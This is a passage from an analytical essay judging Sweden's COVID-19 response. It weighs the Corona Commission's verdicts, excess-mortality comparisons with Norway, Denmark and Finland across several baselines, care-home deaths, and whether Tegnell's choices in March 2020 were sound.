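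In June, Tegnell said that if Sweden met the same illness again, knowing what it now knew, its response would fall between what it had done and what the rest of the world had done (Lindeberg, 2020, *Sweden chose a looser lockdown*). This was a lesson for next time, like Jill's when she learned which drug would have cured her patient. Many people took it as an admission of error, but it left open whether he had chosen badly in March.

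The mood changed within weeks. Warner (2020), in *Sweden's top virologist has a message on how to defeat coronavirus*, recalled in August that Sweden had been labelled the "world's cautionary tale" only a month before. By then just 44 Swedes had died of COVID-19 in a week, cases were climbing in Spain and Britain, and Tegnell felt vindicated, according to the same Fortune article. He should have been as patient in August as he was in May, when the figures were bad and he told reporters that conclusions about which country was doing better "will have to wait" (quoted in Olofsson, 2025, *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*).

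To his credit, he also made a forecast that others could check. In July he told the news site UnHerd that immunity would probably make new outbreaks easier to limit in Sweden, and that people would see in the autumn whether countries with little immunity could keep infections low. In November and December Sweden had a second large wave of deaths, while its neighbours had very few excess deaths.

### The Corona Commission

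After pressure from opposition parties, the government set up an independent Corona Commission, which reported three times. In the first report, published by the Swedish government (2020) in December, the Commission found that Sweden had been right to try to protect old people in particular but had so far failed. In October 2021 the Commission (2021) called the whole response slow. It was harshest about testing, where local and national authorities had argued over who should pay until the first wave had passed. In April 2020 the government set a target of 100,000 tests a week, which it reached in September.

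The Commission still declined to judge the voluntary approach itself, because it first wanted to know what information the decision-makers had when they chose it. In February 2022 the Commission (2022) called that approach "fundamentally correct". It also approved of keeping schools open for younger children and of the government's fast, generous economic aid.

But the commission thought that Sweden had done too little, too late. It said that Sweden should have told people returning from skiing holidays at the end of February to stay at home for a week, banned entry to the country by mid-March, and temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and other crowded indoor places. It criticised the agency for waiting for evidence instead of acting like a fire service, which sends plenty of engines and calls back any it doesn't need. It also thought that the agency should have recommended masks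 indoors and on public transport once they were no longer scarce, and that the government had accepted the agency's advice almost uncritically until late autumn and failed to take charge.

Like the inquiry into the Iraq war, the Commission judged people by what they knew or should have known. For example, it thought the ban on care home visits was justified because in spring 2020 it was reasonable to expect the ban to help, even though it may have achieved nothing. Later research suggested that staff, not relatives, had brought the virus in.

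Its case against long lockdowns is less careful. It argues that their effect must be uncertain because many countries that used them fared much worse than Sweden. But some governments locked down because their outbreaks were already severe, and a fair comparison would account for that.

### Counting deaths over three years

Forthun, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated excess deaths for each year from 2020 to 2022, adjusting for age and sex. Added up from the start of the pandemic, their figures per 100,000 people are:

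| Up to the end of | Sweden | Norway | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| 2021 | 92 | 33 | 34 | 60 |
| 2022 | 117 | 121 | 86 | 190 |

In the July 2020 interview, Tegnell asked critics to wait about 12 months before judging him. On these figures, Sweden would still have looked by far the worst of the four countries then. It drew level with Norway only in 2022, after all four had lifted their restrictions and the virus had spread widely among Sweden's neighbours. The three-year totals are also uncertain. Sweden's could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 240, so nobody can confidently rank it against Norway or Denmark.

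The ranking also changes with the baseline, which is the number of deaths a researcher would have expected without the pandemic. Burström and colleagues used two baselines, and Forthun and colleagues' figures give a third. Excess deaths for 2020–2022, as a percentage of expected deaths, were:

| Baseline | Sweden | Norway | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly deaths in 2015–2019 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 9.4% |
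| Population forecasts made before the pandemic | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Trend in death rates over 2010–2019, adjusted for age and sex | 4.8% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.4% |

Sweden comes first on two of these baselines and second on the other. The 2015–2019 average is the crudest because it ignores the growing number of very old people, which would have raised deaths anyway, and so it makes Denmark look worse than it was. The third baseline allows for ageing but also assumes that death rates would have kept falling as they had since 2010, which lowers expected deaths and so raises the excess. Few Swedes died in 2019, and influenza killed many Danes in the winter of 2017–18, so a short baseline that includes those unusual years makes Denmark look better and Sweden look worse.

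Sweden compares less favourably on deaths that doctors or health agencies attributed to COVID-19. By the end of 2023 it had reported 257 per 100,000 people, Finland 206, Denmark 162 and Norway 106. These figures depend on how much each country tested and how it recorded causes of death, so many researchers prefer excess deaths. But excess deaths are also affected by changes that have little to do with a country's policy, and they may not show early deaths among people who would have died within a year or two anyway.

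That was the main objection to a Swedish newspaper's report in March 2023 that Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union. Lindström (2024), in *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, pointed out that 60% of Sweden's excess deaths came in 2020, while 80% of Norway's came in 2022. If Sweden's had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 people would have lived longer. Lindström puts the gain at 14,000 years of life by assuming that all of them would have died in 2022. Norway had 20% of its excess deaths in 2021, though, so on the same reasoning some of the Swedes would have gained only one year:

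11,897 excess deaths × (0.12 × 1 year + 0.48 × 2 years) ≈ 12,800 years

Even this lower figure is a serious loss that the three-year total doesn't show. *Five years on* (Baraniuk, 2025) quotes Forthun as saying of Norway that "we probably kept some older and vulnerable people alive for a longer period".

### Schools, incomes and liberty

Sweden's policy looks best when judged by schooling, since younger children kept seeing their teachers and classmates. The policy is harder to credit with protecting the economy. The Commission found that earned income per person fell by almost 3% between March and December 2020, and that welfare payments and emergency aid offset more than 40% of the loss. The other Nordic countries gave similar aid, and all four economies shrank by roughly 1 to 3% that year, so keeping restaurants open made no obvious difference.

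Swedes also kept more of their personal freedom than people in most of Europe, which the Commission counted as a significant benefit. That freedom was worth less to people such as bus drivers and nurses, who could not choose to stay at home as office workers could. Care home residents had the least freedom. Many died without seeing their relatives because of a visiting ban that the Commission thought the government should have reviewed much sooner.

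### Whether care homes were a failure of execution

Defenders often say that the strategy was sound and the care homes let it down. Tegnell told Dorroh (2020), in *Sweden’s Top Epidemiologist Challenges Conventional Wisdom on COVID-19*, that care homes accounted for more than half of Sweden's deaths and were the big explanation for its higher toll. The July 2020 figures allow a rough check. Sweden had 0.54 deaths per 1,000 people, Denmark 0.10 and Norway 0.05. If half of Sweden's deaths were in care homes, then leaving out all of them, while still counting every death in the other two countries, gives:

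0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27

That is still almost three times Denmark's rate and more than five times Norway's. Care homes accounted for a similar share of all COVID-19 deaths in Sweden (38%) and Denmark (37%) up to October 2021. The virus had spread much further in Sweden, and the Commission thought this was probably the most important cause of the deaths in care homes.

Some of the failures were plainly in execution. Two national agencies saw in early February 2020 that protective equipment might run short, but nobody began checking the care homes' supplies until April. Health inspectors later examined the records of 847 residents and found that up to a fifth had not been assessed by a doctor.

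Still, the strategy required Sweden to let the virus circulate while keeping it out of care homes, and Tegnell said in May that investigators had known for a long time that hygiene there was poor. The Commission called the belief that Sweden could protect old people "more of a hope than a plan of action". A plan is bad if it depends on something the planners know to be weak, so the strategy itself deserves part of the blame.

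### Whether the choice was sound in March 2020

Keeping primary schools open was reasonable in March 2020, because closing them would certainly cause harm, with uncertain benefit. Relying on voluntary measures for the long run was also reasonable if vaccines were a year away. The decision not to take stronger measures in the first few weeks was the weak point.

Waiting for better information is hard to undo when a virus is spreading fast, whereas a firm unsure whether to build a factory can often wait and lose little. If infections double every four days, a government that waits 12 days to see how serious they are will have eight times as many. Closures are easier to reverse. A restaurant that closes for a month can reopen, and Denmark began reopening its schools in mid-April.

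Officials could have had good reason to order closures without being sure they would work. Suppose they gave a month of closures a one-in-five chance of saving 5,000 lives, which is a third of the lowest estimate above, and otherwise expected them to save nobody. The closures would save 1,000 lives on average. A government could still have decided that this was too few to justify the disruption, but it would have had to compare the two. Sweden's government mostly left such comparisons to a single agency, and the Commission found that neither the government nor the agency had made enough use of outside scientists.

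This judgment depends little on hindsight. Northern Italy's outbreak was in the news, old people were known to be most at risk, and Norway and Denmark acted on much the same information. In one respect, hindsight makes the authorities look worse than they were, because the virus was probably spreading much faster in early March than their figures showed. But they had few figures partly because they tested so few people.

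Tegnell had a fair point about the law, which he could not change. The government could have changed it, and Norway and Denmark passed new laws quickly. Sweden did not begin work on its temporary pandemic law until August 2020, and it came into force only in January 2021. According to Sweden Herald's *Sweden proposes tougher pandemic rules, including health checks for travelers* (2026), the government has proposed a permanent version, to start in April 2027. It would let ministers limit gatherings, order health checks on travellers and isolate people in care homes, but it would not oblige a future government to use these powers.

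### How much was luck

Sweden was unlucky at the start. Stockholm's schools had their winter break in the last week of February, when many families were skiing in Italy and Austria, and European regions with a break that week went on to have appreciably more excess deaths than others. Some people also point to Sweden's low mortality in 2019, which left more frail people alive when the virus arrived. Burström and colleagues cite a comparison with Denmark in which this explained only a small part of the difference between the two countries.

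Sweden's geography cannot explain why it did worse than Norway and Finland in 2020, because they are sparsely populated too. Geography, good health care, trust in the authorities and high vaccine uptake may help explain why the Nordic countries did better than most of Europe. Comparing Sweden with Britain or Italy therefore gives Tegnell credit for advantages he did not create.

Vaccines arrived at the start of 2021, a little sooner than Tegnell had expected in March 2020. They did more good in countries that had put off most of their infections. Nobody could have counted on vaccines in March 2020, but anyone who saw even a modest chance of an early one had a reason to delay infections. Sweden's low excess mortality in 2021 and 2022 probably had several causes, including vaccination, immunity from earlier infections, and the deaths in 2020 of people who would otherwise have died in those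 years. The effect of those earlier deaths is no credit to the policy. Immunity did eventually help, as Tegnell had said it would, but too late to prevent the second wave.

### What defenders and critics can each claim

A defender can say that Sweden kept its younger children in school and most of its people free, never ran out of hospital beds, and finished three years with no more excess deaths than its neighbours. People could also put up with the policy for a long time, as Tegnell promised. Predictions of around 60,000 deaths turned out to be wrong, although they were based on much more infection than Sweden allowed.

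A critic can reply that thousands of people died in 2020 who could have lived to be vaccinated, and that the authorities ignored warnings. Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, cite emails in which officials speculated about using children to build up immunity, while saying in public that children hardly spread the virus. If herd immunity was a hidden aim, the public could not judge the policy properly, and the case against it is much stronger. Olofsson warns against explaining the whole response by the character of a few officials, who were working from an existing pandemic plan and very uncertain projections. That plan was written for influenza and assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading.

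The emails show that some officials considered herd immunity, but they don't show that it decided the policy. The Commission's mixed verdict fits the evidence available in March 2020 better than either side's verdict does. Sweden's long-run approach was defensible, but its approach in the first month was poor.

### Judging without a share price

A judge of Sweden's policy has to decide what a year of school or a month of free movement is worth, because no market prices them. The gains of Musk's backers, by contrast, can be worked out from SpaceX's share price. Lindström's figure for the loss of life, as corrected above, comes to about 11 hours for each of Sweden's 10.4 million people. If the 7,000 would each have lived another ten years, the loss would be about two and a half days per person. Many people would give up that much life to keep schools open and avoid a lockdown.

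But the loss fell unequally. Almost 90% of those who died in 2020 were over 70, and the poor and people born abroad were also at greater risk. Unlike Musk's backers, who chose to invest and shared in the gain, care home residents did not choose the policy, and most of them gained nothing from open restaurants. Neither Tegnell nor the ministers stood to lose anything comparable if they were wrong.

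The aims were also in dispute, and the official documents did not resolve this. The agency's 2019 pandemic plan aimed to minimise both deaths and other harm to society, but did not specify how to weigh one against the other. Two Swedes could agree on every figure in the tables above and still disagree about whether to close restaurants for a month so that an elderly stranger might live until 2022.
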